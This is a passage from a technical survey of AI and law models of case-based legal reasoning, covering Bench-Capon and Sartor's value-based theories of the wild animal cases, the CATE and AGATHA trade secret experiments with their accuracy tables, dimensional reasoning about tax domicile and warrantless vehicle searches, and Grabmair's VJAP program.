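In T3 the defendant uses the land to distinguish *Keeble*. He combines the plaintiff's livelihood and his being on his own land into one rule, and infers from *Keeble* only that this combined rule outranks the possession rule. T3b explains *Keeble* without helping the plaintiff in *Young*, who was at sea. But it doesn't help the defendant either, because the plaintiff's livelihood rule still conflicts with the possession rule in *Young*, and with no preference between them they defeat each other. To win, the defendant has to add, in T3c, that less litigation outranks productivity. No precedent supports this preference, so it is arbitrary.

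In T4 the defendant accepts the plaintiff's reading of *Keeble*, ignores the land and adds his own livelihood. The first stage, T4a, leaves *Young* unresolved. The plaintiff's livelihood rule outranks the possession rule, and the two livelihood rules defeat each other because they promote the same value. The defendant then merges his two factors into one rule, which promotes productivity and less litigation, and ranks these two values together above productivity alone. The merged rule outranks the plaintiff's, so the second stage, T4b, explains *Young*. T4b also explains *Pierson*, where only the possession rule applies, and *Keeble*, where the merged rule doesn't apply because Hickeringill was not earning a living.

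One step in T4b does not fit the definitions. Bench-Capon and Sartor say that the defendant introduces the value preference and derives the rule preference from it. But arbitrary-value-preference can only rank a single value above another single value, and here he needs to rank a pair. He can get the same result by using arbitrary-rule-preference to rank the merged rule above the plaintiff's rule, which adds the value preference automatically.

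The online manuscript of the 2003 paper also contains some slips in these theories. It sometimes uses "Msec" for the property value, a label left over from an earlier version by Bench-Capon and Sartor, *Theory Based Explanation of Case Law Domains*, where the value was "more security of possession". Its listing of T4b gives *Pierson* the factor of the plaintiff's livelihood instead of no possession. The listing also includes the land as a factor and omits the defendant's livelihood. As printed, T4b could not explain *Pierson*, because the only rule that would apply favours Post. The earlier version lists T4b correctly.

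Under these definitions, the plaintiff has no answer to T4b. Any theory that includes the defendant's livelihood also contains the primitive rule based on it, which conflicts with the plaintiff's livelihood rule. Since both rules promote productivity, the plaintiff can't rank his own rule higher, even arbitrarily, and he has no other rule that applies to *Young*. He can win only with a theory that omits the defendant's livelihood, as T2 does. He can't argue within the model that this factor is irrelevant, because rules can attack only rules with the opposite outcome. The defendant still needs his extra preference to win, since without it T4a ends in a draw.

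The defendant wins *Young* under both T3c and T4b, but the two theories would lead to different outcomes in other cases. If a holidaymaker drove away a fisherman's catch, the fisherman would lose under T3c and win under T4b.

Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest, following Berman and Hafner, that T4b was the judges' theory in *Young*. It can't be their whole theory, because it doesn't account for the court's view that Parliament should decide what counts as unfair competition.

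### Citing, countering and distinguishing as changes to a theory

The moves from HYPO become ways of changing a theory. To cite a case, a party adds it to the theory along with whatever the theory needs to explain it. When the defendant cites *Pierson* in T1, he needs only one rule. When the plaintiff cites *Keeble* in T2, he also needs a preference, because the theory already contains a rule for the defendant. Citing the most on-point precedent lets a party build a more specific rule, which leaves out fewer factors for the opponent to bring in.

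A counterexample is strongest when it is more on point than the case the opponent cited. The new theory can then explain both precedents and give the current case the opposite outcome, as T2 does by adding *Keeble* to *Pierson*. If the counterexample is only as on point as the opponent's case, it exposes a gap in the opponent's theory but doesn't by itself provide a better one. The opponent can then distinguish the counterexample, and both parties may end up relying on arbitrary preferences.

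A party distinguishes a case by adding a factor to the theory rather than another case. When the defendant adds the land as a factor in T3, the plaintiff's preference for livelihood over lack of possession is no longer needed to explain *Keeble*, because a more cautious preference explains the same decision. Bench-Capon and Sartor conclude that the plaintiff's preference has become arbitrary. That seems slightly too strong, because the preference is still consistent with *Keeble* and preferences-from-case would still allow it. The defendant has shown only that the precedent does not require it. T4b also distinguishes *Keeble*, but by a factor found only in *Young*, and it achieves more than T3b because of the value attached to that factor.

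The argument that a weakness is not fatal fits the model less well. A weakness could be fatal only if the law required a certain factor to be present or absent, but in this model precedents supply only defeasible rules. Bench-Capon and Sartor reinterpret the move as a precaution. The party adds cases that its side won despite extra factors favoring the opponent, so that the opponent gains less by raising those factors later.

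Two moves that CATO introduced, emphasising and downplaying a distinction, need an extended model in which rules can form chains, because they rely on CATO's hierarchy of factors. Bench-Capon and Sartor illustrate the extension with a patient who suffered harm in hospital because a doctor failed to give a therapy. There was no contract between them. The patient relies on a precedent in which a doctor was liable for a similar omission, but in that case there was a contract. The argument goes as follows:

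1. The patient argues that the harm outweighs the fact that the doctor merely failed to act. This ranks health above liberty, the value behind not holding people liable for omissions.
2. The doctor distinguishes the precedent by its contract, which serves the value of trust. On her theory, only health and trust together outrank liberty.
3. The patient downplays the distinction. The contract mattered because it implied a promise of careful treatment, and a doctor who practises in a hospital makes the same promise.
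4. The doctor replies that the contract also involved payment in return for treatment, which serves the value of reciprocity, and that she is liable only if this is present too.

The patient could answer that the doctor was going to be paid for her hospital work anyway, and the argument could continue from there.

At the third step, the patient does not challenge the doctor's ranking of health and trust above liberty. That ranking now supports him, because the contract and the hospital practice both serve trust. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning*, Prakken's parallel account, also lets the parties argue about distinctions in terms of values. In an early version that Bench-Capon and Sartor describe, a party can downplay a distinction only if some factor in the current case promotes the same value as the distinguishing factor. This rule is simpler than a hierarchy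 of factors but more restrictive.

A party emphasises a distinction by pointing out that the opponent cannot downplay the difference and so needs an arbitrary preference to repair his theory. This move does not change the theory.

### Is a larger set of values always better?

The defendant's win in T4b depends on ranking productivity and less litigation together above productivity alone. No precedent supports this ranking, but it seems hard to deny. If both values are good, a decision that promotes both should be better than a decision that promotes only one.

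The 2000 version of the model made this a general principle. One of its twelve constructors ranked any set of values above any smaller set contained within it. The preference that decides *Young* therefore did not count as arbitrary, and Bench-Capon and Sartor concluded that the plaintiff could not produce a better theory. They had dropped this constructor by 2001 because, they wrote, promoting only one of two incompatible values can be better than promoting both.

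They give no example, but a deadline for bringing claims could serve as one. A court could promote certainty by enforcing the deadline strictly, or fairness by judging each late claim on its merits. If it enforced the deadline with a vague exception for deserving cases, it would be trying to promote both. People might then not be able to predict whether a late claim would succeed, and some deserving claimants would still be turned away.

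Bench-Capon and Sartor still expect people to accept the larger set in most cases. They suggest an optional constructor that would separate such preferences from merely arbitrary ones. Without it, the preference in T4b counts as arbitrary, though it is far more plausible than the one in T3c, which ranks less litigation above productivity.

Productivity and less litigation do not obviously interfere with each other in *Young*. A clear rule about possession probably helps fishermen, who can then tell when a catch is theirs. The assumption that the two livelihoods cancel out is more doubtful. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge that their explanation of *Young* depends on it and ignores how much each livelihood promotes productivity. If rivals may empty a net that is almost closed, people may be less willing to invest in nets. Finding for the defendant would then do less for productivity than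 finding for the plaintiff. The defendant would no longer have everything the plaintiff has and more, so comparing the sets would not settle the case.

A preference for larger sets also doesn't settle how to rank sets that overlap only partly or not at all. Bench-Capon and Sartor consider a poacher who has caught a saleable animal on someone else's land. Deciding for him would promote productivity and less litigation, while deciding against him would promote only property. They think he should lose because most people regard poaching as undesirable, so the decision that promotes more values is not always the right one.

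Prakken's method gives that result. Like the 2013 schemes, it ignores the values both sides share and compares the highest-ranked value left on each side. A set of values always beats a smaller set it contains, because the smaller set has no values left to compare. If property ranks above productivity and productivity above less litigation, property alone beats the other two together. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept this for the poacher but doubt that it is right in general.

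Jaap Hage proposed a more cautious method, which ranks two sets of values only where nobody could reasonably object and otherwise treats them as incomparable. Bench-Capon and Sartor called Hage's account "safe" and Prakken's "bold". They did not choose between the two, because they thought researchers should first study how values are used in legal practice. Their model instead lets each party state its preferences between sets of values one at a time. The safe method would be little help to a judge in a hard case, who has to decide even when the sets are incomparable.

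## Choosing between rival theories and testing them on real cases

The theories T3c and T4b both explain why the defendant won *Young*, but they would lead to different decisions in other disputes. A judge therefore needs grounds for preferring one theory to another. Bench-Capon and Sartor think people compare theories by their coherence, roughly how well the parts fit together. They offer four criteria for coherence rather than a precise definition.

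### Four criteria

The first test is explanatory power. A theory should explain as many precedents as possible, although some precedents matter more than others because they are recent or come from a higher court. How much more depends on the legal system, so Bench-Capon and Sartor claim only that one theory has more explanatory power than another if it explains every precedent the other explains and some more besides. On this test, T2 beats T1 because it also explains *Keeble*.

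A theory should also be consistent. Its rules may conflict, because preferences settle such conflicts, but its preferences must not contradict each other. Some contradictions appear only when three or more preferences are combined. For example, if a theory ranks property above productivity, productivity above less litigation, and less litigation above property, it implies that property ranks above itself.

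Simplicity, the third criterion, favours the theory with fewer factors. But if a theory omits a factor that was present in one of its precedents, the opponent can introduce that factor and undermine the theory's inferences from that precedent. The defendant did this to T2 by pointing out that Keeble was on his own land. Bench-Capon and Sartor call a theory safer the more completely it covers the factors in its cases.

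Finally, a theory should rely on as few arbitrary preferences as possible, because a party can defend them only by appealing to something outside the theory, such as intuition. Bench-Capon and Sartor find only one of their examples convincing, the preference in T4b for two values together over one of them alone.

They do not say how to weigh these criteria against each other. T1 has only one factor and no preferences, so it is the simplest and least arbitrary of the theories but has the least explanatory power.

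### *Keeble* on common land

Bench-Capon and Sartor use a fifth theory, T5, to show that simplicity and safety can favour different theories. T5 adds the plaintiff's land to T4b as a factor. Under T4b, *Keeble* implies that livelihood outranks lack of possession. Under T5, it implies only that livelihood and land together outrank it. Both theories explain *Pierson*, *Keeble* and *Young*, are consistent, and need the same single preference that no precedent supports. They differ only in that T4b is simpler and T5 is safer.

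Suppose Keeble had been luring his ducks on common land. He would still be earning a living and would still lack possession. He would win under T4b. Under T5, the rule based on his livelihood conflicts with the rule based on possession, and T5 does not rank them, so the case is undecided. Keeble could add a preference for productivity over less litigation (T5a), and Hickeringill could add the reverse (T5b), but either preference would be arbitrary. Bench-Capon and Sartor expect Keeble to rely on T4b and Hickeringill on T5b.

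If the court found for the defendant, T5b would explain a decision that T4b could not, which would justify T5b's extra factor. If the court found for the plaintiff, there would be no reason to think the land mattered. Later courts can use the decision to choose between the theories, but the judge in the common-land case has to choose without it.

Bench-Capon and Sartor advise going back to the full text of past opinions. A theory should include a factor if earlier courts relied on it. If they did not, the simpler theory without it is better. Berman and Hafner thought the land played no significant role in any of the three cases, which favours T4b and fits Holt's emphasis on livelihood. So the judges' stated reasons matter when choosing between theories, even though the model ignores them when it infers preferences from outcomes.

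### Measuring coherence with a network

In *A Quantitative Approach to Theory Coherence* (2001), Bench-Capon and Sartor tried to measure coherence numerically. They adapted a method that Paul Thagard had used to explain why scientists replace one theory with another.

The method turns a theory into a network. Each case, rule and preference is a node with a value between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Links of support join nodes that help to build or apply one another, such as a precedent and the rule that explains it. If a rule points to the wrong outcome in a case, it attacks that case, and a preference can block the attack. Decided cases start at 1 and almost everything else at 0. The program then repeats four steps until the values settle:

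1. Lower every node by a small amount, the decay factor, initially 0.1.
2. Add 0.4 times the value of each supporting node, or 0.8 times if one rule logically implies the other.
3. Subtract 0.6 times the value of each attacking node.
4. Cut off any value above 1 or below −1.

T1 has only three nodes: *Pierson*, *Young* and the possession rule. In the first cycle the rule loses 0.1 and gains 0.4 from *Pierson*, which takes it to 0.3. *Young* drops to −0.1 because the rule started at 0 and added nothing to it, but the rule soon raises it. After seven cycles all three nodes are at 1. The average of the nodes measures the theory's coherence.

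| Theory | Bench-Capon and Sartor's own ranking | Average with decay of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Fourth | 1.0 |
| T2 | Third | 0.8 |
| T3c | Second | 0.5 |
| T4b | First | 0.47 |

The measure exactly reverses their ranking. T1 scores best because it avoids all conflict by leaving *Keeble* out. T4b scores worst because the network rejects the outcome the theory was meant to support. No precedent backs the rule based on the defendant's livelihood, so decay lowers that rule's activation before any support reaches it, which lowers the activation of *Young* as well. When Bench-Capon and Sartor halved the decay factor to 0.05, *Young* and the rules behind it rose to 1 and T4b's average rose to 0.87, ahead of T2 and T3c.

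Bench-Capon and Sartor interpret the decay factor as a degree of scepticism about claims far removed from the evidence. A judge using the method would have to decide how sceptical to be, and in this example that decision determines whether T4b ranks above or below its main rivals. Someone must also choose the strengths of the links, the starting values of more and less important precedents, and how to treat decisions that were wrong. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge that the average doesn't adequately reflect explanatory power or simplicity, and they say that only a separate study could show whether lawyers judge theories this way.

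In a last experiment, Bench-Capon and Sartor put all the rules into one network, along with both possible outcomes of *Young*. With the higher decay factor the network rejected both outcomes, and with the lower one it accepted the defendant's win. They were surprised that both runs gave Keeble's land, rather than his livelihood, as the reason he won. The livelihood rule did worse because it also supports a win for the plaintiff in *Young*, which the network had rejected. The reading of *Keeble* therefore depended on *Young*, which was supposed to be undecided.

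### CATE's 32 cases

The wild animal cases are too few to show whether such theories work for a real body of law. In 2005 Chorley and Bench-Capon used their editor, CATE, on 32 trade secret cases. They built and adjusted their theories on 14 cases and kept the other 18 for testing. Analysts had described the cases by hand using CATO's 26 factors. Chorley and Bench-Capon, who stress that they are not legal experts, linked each factor to one of five values: confidentiality agreements, reasonable efforts to protect a secret, legitimate means of competing, the discouragement of questionable means, and the material worth of the information.

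They built theories in three ways:

- The safe method applies Prakken and Sartor's cautious reading of precedents to four cases.
- The simple method uses as few factors as possible. Five were enough to give the winner of every building case at least one factor, and two cases supplied the preferences.
- The value-driven method starts from a ranking that seemed sensible to the researchers and then looks for cases to support it. They put agreements first, then legitimate means, then reasonable efforts, with questionable means and material worth last.

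When CATE runs a theory, the highest-ranked rule that applies decides the case. Where a theory left rules unranked, the researchers could reorder them by hand to fit the cases used to build the theory. They ran each theory once with the factors chosen for it and again with all 26, ranking the extra factors by their values.

They also tried four ways of comparing the two sides. "Best factor" compares the highest-ranked factor on each side, while "cancellation" first removes the values that both sides share. The other two rank factors that serve the same value. "Exceptions" prefers a factor that favours the side its value usually works against, and "CATO" prefers the factors with strong links in CATO's hierarchy. The table gives the errors on the 18 test cases, counting a failure to answer as an error:

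| Comparison | Safe theory (chosen / all factors) | Simple theory (chosen / all factors) | Value-driven theory (chosen / all factors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best factor | 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 4 |
| Cancellation | 8 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 3 |
| Exceptions | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 4 |
| CATO | 3 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 4 |

These results are poor. Plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so a program that always answered "plaintiff" would get 14 right. Only four of the 24 combinations did better than that, and 15 did worse. Even the best result, 15 correct out of 18, is compatible with a true accuracy between about 61 and 94 percent.

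### Seven questions about theories

Chorley and Bench-Capon ran the experiments to answer seven questions that the 2003 model had left open.

1. **How should one select cases and extract rules?** After adjustment, every method fitted the 14 building cases with at most one error, but none did well on the test cases and none was clearly best.
2. **Should a theory include all the available factors?** Chorley and Bench-Capon recommend this for the safe and value-driven theories. On the test cases, it helped the value-driven theory under every comparison, but it hurt the safe theory under three of the four and the simple theory under all four.
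3. **Do values show how important a factor is?** They say there is evidence for this, because factors ranked only by their values improved the results. On the test cases, this held consistently only for the value-driven theory.
4. **How should one compare sets of values?** Cancellation helped on the building cases but not reliably on the test cases. Giving each value a weight and adding up the weights on each side worked better, with between one and five errors over all 32 cases.
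5. **Can a general principle rank factors that share a value?** The exceptions and CATO methods saved some adjustment by hand but did no better on new cases.
6. **Do factors promote their values to different degrees?** Weights that distinguished strong from weak factors gave one to three errors in 32. Placing the factors for each value on a scale of strength gave one or two.
7. **Do several factors for the same value add up?** Counting every factor, rather than counting each value once, changed one result by a single case. The paper nevertheless concludes that factors "appear to have some cumulative effect".

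The better scores in the answers to questions 4 and 6 combine results from the building cases and the test cases, so they don't show how well the weights work on new disputes. The researchers could also improve the results for the scales of strength by moving factors along them until they found the best positions.

With weights and its five chosen factors, the simple theory made only one error in 32 cases, but this score, one of the best, is partly an accident. Three of the test cases, all of which plaintiffs won, contain none of the five factors. Each of these cases totals zero, so a correct answer depends on counting zero as a win for the plaintiff. One of the three is *Mineral Deposits*, which the simple theory got right only because of this rule and most of the weighted theories got wrong. Chorley and Bench-Capon explain that the court cared about a feature the factors don't capture.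 A legal commentary suggests this feature was that the defendant had reverse engineered a product on loan in confidence.

### AGATHA's automatic search

With CATE, a person selects the precedents and preferences, and choosing well takes skill. *AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) describes a program that makes these choices itself. The program starts from one dispute, called the seed, and argues both sides of it. Each side can cite a precedent, counter with another, or distinguish what the other side has put forward. Every move runs some of the model's constructors to produce a new theory. AGATHA discards any theory under which the side making the move does not win.

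AGATHA generated ten theories for *Young*. Some were duplicates, and the ten included the theories Bench-Capon and Sartor had built by hand. The number grows quickly with more precedents. With *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, as the seed, AGATHA generated 106 theories from four precedents and 2,855 from eight. To use all the precedents, it needs a way to ignore unpromising theories.

Its heuristic search is a variant of A*, which estimates how far each option is from the goal and explores the closest first. Here the goal is an ideal theory with a single rule preference that explains every case. A companion program, ETHEL, scores each theory in points that resemble Bench-Capon and Sartor's criteria:

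- Up to 100 points for simplicity, falling by 10 percent with each additional rule preference, with a deduction for arbitrary ones.
- Up to 100 points for the percentage of cases the theory explains with its own factors, and up to 100 more for the percentage it explains with all the factors. A case with no answer counts as half right.
- A bonus for theories that come later in the argument, and another if the opponent has no reply.

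AGATHA adds the gap between this score and the ideal to the cost of the next move, which is 50 for countering with a precedent and 200 for distinguishing with an arbitrary preference. It then develops the theory with the lowest total. Chorley and Bench-Capon chose the points and costs partly for their effects, so ETHEL makes the trade-off between the criteria explicit but does not justify it.

With *Mason* as the seed and all the precedents available, AGATHA generated 2,427 theories, the best of which explained 31 of 33 cases. When it could use only the most on-point precedents, no theory explained more than 27. Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest that a precedent unlike the dispute as a whole may still be very relevant to one issue in it.

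The seed made a large difference. *Technicon*, which has four factors for the plaintiff and three for the defendant, also led to a theory that explained 31 cases. *Ferranti*, where the plaintiff has only one factor, led to a theory that explained 8. Once the program added all the factors, that theory explained 24, two more than always answering "plaintiff" would get right.

In another version, each side looked three moves ahead and tried to leave its opponent without a good reply. This gave similar scores from only 779 theories. But when Chorley and Bench-Capon gave the two sides different precedents, the best theory for *Mason* explained 29 cases, and most explained fewer. They suggest that a side can win without a very good theory if its opponent is badly equipped. A judge who relies on the parties to produce the theories would have the same problem.

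AGATHA's high scores weren't measured on new cases, because ETHEL ran every theory on the whole set of cases and used the results to decide which theories to develop. If a program picks the best of two thousand theories by how many cases they explain, the winner will probably fit some of those cases by coincidence. CATE's theories show how large this effect can be. They made at most one error on the cases used to adjust them and at least three on the others.

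### Issue-based prediction and simpler methods

The strongest rival was IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), the program by Brüninghaus and Ashley that took its factors from SMILE or from human analysts. As Bench-Capon describes it, IBP breaks a trade secret claim into the issues the plaintiff has to prove, such as whether he tried to keep the information secret. It works out which side the factors favour on each issue and combines the answers. It gives extra weight to "knock-out" factors, which nearly always accompany a win for the side they favour, and ignores an issue if only weak factors bear on it.

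The table compares IBP with AGATHA and three simpler methods. Naive Bayes is a standard statistical technique that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence and does not represent issues, values or arguments. The last row follows from the outcomes of CATE's cases.

| Method | Cases | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 186 | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 186 | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5 |
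| HYPO, used for prediction | 186 | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3 |
| AGATHA, exhaustive search | 32 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 93.7 |
| AGATHA, heuristic search | 32 | 29 | 3 | 0 | 90.6 |
| Always "plaintiff" | 32 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 65.6 |

AGATHA's figures are not comparable with IBP's, even though they appear to match. Most of the analysed cases were never released to other researchers, so AGATHA used a much smaller set, in which a single case changes the score by three percentage points. It also used those cases to guide its search. Later programs used the same 32 cases. Successive versions of one of them, ANGELIC, got 25, then 29, then 31 right, partly because its developers kept revising it in response to its mistakes.

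The most informative result is that Naive Bayes, which has no model of legal reasoning, got only nine fewer cases right than IBP. Most of the information needed to predict these outcomes must therefore be in the factors that human analysts supplied, which fits the drop in accuracy when SMILE assigned them instead. HYPO was right in 93 percent of the cases it answered, but it gave no answer in more than a quarter of all cases. That would be a serious defect in a judge, though the results suggest that HYPO could detect when the precedents agreed.

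Even if a theory predicted decisions well, it might not justify them well. Chorley and Bench-Capon observe that methods that produce bad legal explanations can often predict case law well. Their own value-driven theory ranks discouraging bribery and deception among its least important values. That ranking may fit the 14 cases used to build the theory, but a judge would find it hard to defend to the losing party. The experiments show that a theory can be consistent, in Bench-Capon and Sartor's sense, and fit nearly all of a few dozen decisions. They give little evidence that such a theory would decide new cases better than a simple statistical method.

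### Repeating the tests with language models

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the CATE or AGATHA experiments with language models. The closest tests cover parts of the task. Gray and colleagues used language models to find factors and statistical models to predict outcomes. The tests of distinctions and three-ply arguments did not require the models to build a theory that explains a whole set of decisions. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* calls for combining the older, expert-built models with language models, which could do some of the slow work of describing a field of law.

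A repeat would be fairly easy to set up. A language model could propose the factors, rules and preferences, and a program like CATE could check them for consistency and run them on cases the model had not used. But the old trade secret cases would make a poor test, because they have been in print for decades, along with analyses of many of them, and a current model may reproduce the outcomes from its training data. A fair test would need recent decisions or invented ones.

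## Weighing values that are promoted to different degrees

Suppose a fishing crew will lose a season's catch unless it drags its net across the edge of a private beach, leaving a few marks in the sand. The owner sues to keep the crew off. A court that ranks property above productivity finds for the owner, and would reason the same way if the crew wanted to bulldoze the beach, because the ranking ignores how much a decision promotes or harms each value.

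In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat differences in how far values are promoted as a serious problem for models that rank values. They think experiments such as those with AGATHA suggest that a large gain in a lower-ranked value can outweigh a small gain in a higher-ranked one. Anyone modelling this must decide whether a decision simply promotes a value or promotes it by some amount, and whether a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Researchers have proposed several answers but have not agreed on any.

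### From inclusion to numbers

We can adapt the rule that a larger set of values beats a smaller one it contains. To account for degrees, we prefer a decision that does at least as well as the other on every value and better on at least one. But this doesn't settle the beach example, where one decision is better for property and the other is better for productivity.

Prakken's method, which goes by the highest-ranked value, always favours property here, however slight the damage.

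Numerical weights avoid both problems. Suppose property has a weight of 3 and productivity a weight of 2, and we score each effect from 0 to 1 and multiply it by the weight. Letting the crew cross harms property by 0.1, which counts for 0.3. Stopping it harms productivity by 0.9, which counts for 1.8, so the crew wins. If the crew wanted to bulldoze the beach, the harm to property might be 0.9, which counts for 2.7, and the owner would win. Chorley and Bench-Capon also found that their theories fitted their trade secret cases better with weights than with a plain ranking, though they had set many of the weights using the same cases.

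The legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed a formula of this kind for conflicts between principles. Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, presents it as follows:

W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × R(i)) / (I(j) × W(j) × R(j))

I is how seriously the decision would interfere with a principle, W is the principle's importance in the abstract, and R is how reliable the assumptions about the interference are. Principle i prevails if the result is above 1. In the original beach case, with both assumptions fully reliable, property scores 0.3 / 1.8, or one sixth, so it gives way. If the crew had so little evidence of its likely loss that R for productivity was 0.1, property would score about 1.67 and prevail.

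Many constitutional courts reason in a similar way when they review laws and official measures, a process lawyers call proportionality review. They ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether a less harmful measure would serve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the remaining harm. Only the last question requires weighing one value against another. If the crew could use a public path at no extra cost, it could not justify crossing the beach, regardless of whether property or productivity matters more. Sartor examined proportionality review in 2010 by considering how much each available choice would affect several values, and Grabmair refers readers to that work for its detailed treatment of quantitative trade-offs.

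### Drawing a line between two dimensions

With fixed weights, one value always trades against another at the same rate. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*, let the rate vary. Their example is a taxpayer who claims to have moved her tax domicile out of the United Kingdom. A longer absence helps her claim, and a larger share of income still earned in the UK hurts it. Each case is a point on a plane with these two dimensions as its axes, and a line separates the cases where the claim succeeds from those where it fails.

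In their illustration, nobody succeeds with an absence of less than 12 months. From 12 to 18 months, the UK share that a successful claimant may have rises steeply. It then rises more slowly until 30 months, when it stops at 75 percent. If x is the absence in months and y is the highest permitted share, the two sloping pieces are:

- y = m(x − 12) between 12 and 18 months
- y = 6m + n(x − 18) between 18 and 30 months, with n smaller than m

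The published equations, y = mx and y = nx, omit the constants needed to make the pieces meet. With m at 7.5 and n at 2.5, the line reaches 45 percent at 18 months and 75 percent at 30. An extra month abroad makes up for 7.5 percentage points of UK income at first, but only 2.5 later. Atkinson and Bench-Capon interpret the slope as the relative weight of the two values at that point.

Converting each dimension into a yes-or-no factor would lose this line. A court could still require a minimum absence and a maximum UK share, but it could not let an unusually low share make up for a shorter absence.

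### Searching a vehicle without a warrant

Bench-Capon's two dimensions for vehicle searches, urgency and expected privacy, form the same kind of plane, with urgency on the horizontal axis and privacy on the vertical. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the automobile exception lets police search some vehicles without a warrant.

Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Dialogues in US Supreme Court Oral Hearings*, trace the exception through *Carroll*, *Opperman* and *Carney*. Bench-Capon and Prakken, in *Using Argument Schemes for Hypothetical Reasoning in Law*, add *Chadwick*. The positions in this table are approximate:

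| Case | Urgency | Expected privacy | Warrant needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carroll* (1925): car stopped while carrying contraband | High | Low | No |
| *Opperman* (1976): illegally parked car that police had impounded | None | Low | No |
| *Chadwick* (1977): locked footlocker | Disputable | High | Yes |
| *Carney* (1985): motor home in a city car park | Fairly high | Middling | No |

At the bottom of the plane, where searches intrude little on privacy, urgency does not affect whether a search is lawful. The search in *Opperman* was lawful without any urgency, so a search that intrudes no further on privacy should also be lawful. The comparison is limited, though, because the police in *Opperman* were making an inventory of an impounded car rather than looking for evidence, and the plane has no axis for the purpose of a search.

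A very high expectation of privacy may also decide a case alone. Bench-Capon and Prakken take *Chadwick* to show that urgency was no longer enough to justify a search without a warrant, because people expect more privacy in a locked footlocker than in a car. But the police already had the footlocker in custody, so there was little urgency to outweigh.

*Carney* lies in between. The motor home had an engine and wheels, but also a refrigerator, a table and curtains over all its windows. The US Supreme Court allowed the search, reversing California's highest court. The decision should therefore cover any other vehicle that is at least as easy to drive away and no more private. A court that balances privacy against urgency would require more urgency to allow the search of a more private vehicle.

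The justices also heard argument about how the two considerations combine. California's lawyer argued that mobility alone was enough to justify the search. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, thought privacy had to be considered too. Each way of combining them gives the permitted area a different shape:

- If a search needs both high urgency and low privacy, the permitted area is a rectangle in the bottom right corner. *Opperman* rules this out, because that search was not urgent.
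- If either is enough, the area is L-shaped. This fits all four cases, provided that *Chadwick* was not urgent.
- If the court strikes a balance, the boundary slopes upwards. This fits all four cases too.

The decisions therefore don't show whether the Court applied two separate tests or struck a balance. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on this.

Now suppose the same motor home has stood for months on a residential site, connected to water and electricity. It is more private than the one in *Carney* and less likely to leave soon, but still easier to move than a house. A judge could draw the boundary on either side of it without contradicting the precedents. The test in *Carney* doesn't settle the matter, because it applied to vehicles found in places not regularly used for residential purposes. The judge would have to decide whether privacy or law enforcement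 matters more here, which requires a preference between the values themselves.

### What values do besides ranking rules

In the theories of Bench-Capon and Sartor, values settle conflicts between rules. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that this is only one of several roles, and perhaps not the main one. A law has purposes, and values also explain why its tests include the conditions they do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish these roles:

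- **Both required.** A trade secret must be valuable, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. Joining the conditions with "and" ensures that the court considers both purposes without ranking them.
- **Either enough.** Misappropriation can consist of using the information in breach of confidence or of obtaining it by improper means.
- **Exception.** Useful information counts as valuable unless it is available elsewhere. This does express a preference, because the freedom to find information legitimately prevails over its worth to the owner.
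- **Context.** A court might require a longer absence from a British citizen than from a foreigner who had been working in Britain. The difference would make it easier for people to work abroad and return home.
- **Threshold.** The court decides how much of something is enough to serve a value.
- **Balance.** More of one thing makes up for less of another, as with absence and income.

Different parts of the same law can therefore treat values differently, which seems closer to how statutes work than a single ranking of values for a whole field. Of the three ways of combining yes-or-no conditions, only the exception requires a preference between values.

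In *Dimensions and Values for Legal CBR*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson also claim that no step need involve more than two dimensions, because one can always break a problem into a tree of smaller questions with at most two inputs each. That keeps the geometry simple, but if the first two dimensions yield a single score, which a later step combines with a third dimension, the rate at which the first two trade off can't depend on the third.

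The word "and" also implies that an owner who took no precautions must lose, however valuable the secret. A program that learned from decided cases has tested whether courts are that strict.

### VJAP: weighing effects instead of values

Grabmair built VJAP (Value Judgment-based Argumentative Prediction) as a doctoral project at the University of Pittsburgh. VJAP describes trade secret cases using CATO's factors and considers four values: the plaintiff's property, the plaintiff's confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information.

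VJAP assigns weights to the effects that factors have on these values, rather than ranking the values themselves. A factor can make an interest more or less legitimate, show that its owner protected or waived it, or show that the defendant did or did not interfere with it. One factor can have several effects. For example, if the plaintiff disclosed the information in public, he waived his property and confidentiality interests and strengthened the public's claim to use the information. VJAP has 55 effects in all, each with a weight from 0 to 1.

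Grabmair's main example is *Dynamics Research v Analytic Sciences* (1980). The plaintiff had a unique product, had taken security measures and had obtained a nondisclosure agreement. But the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed the information in public. VJAP argues about such a case as follows:

1. It divides the claim into five issues, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and whether the defendant breached a confidence.
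2. If both sides have factors on an issue, it adds up the weights of their effects. Suppose the security measures and the agreement total 1.2 on secrecy, and the public disclosure totals 0.8. The plaintiff's argument then gets a confidence of 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.6.
3. It lets a side use a strong issue to make up for a weak one. The plaintiff can argue that such valuable information entitles him to an easier standard of proof on breach of confidence.
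4. It looks for precedents in which the winning side benefited from the same trade-off. Each side can then distinguish the other's precedents.
5. It combines the results. Where the plaintiff must prove two things, it takes the lower confidence, and where either is enough, the higher. It predicts a win for the plaintiff if the final figure is above 0.5.

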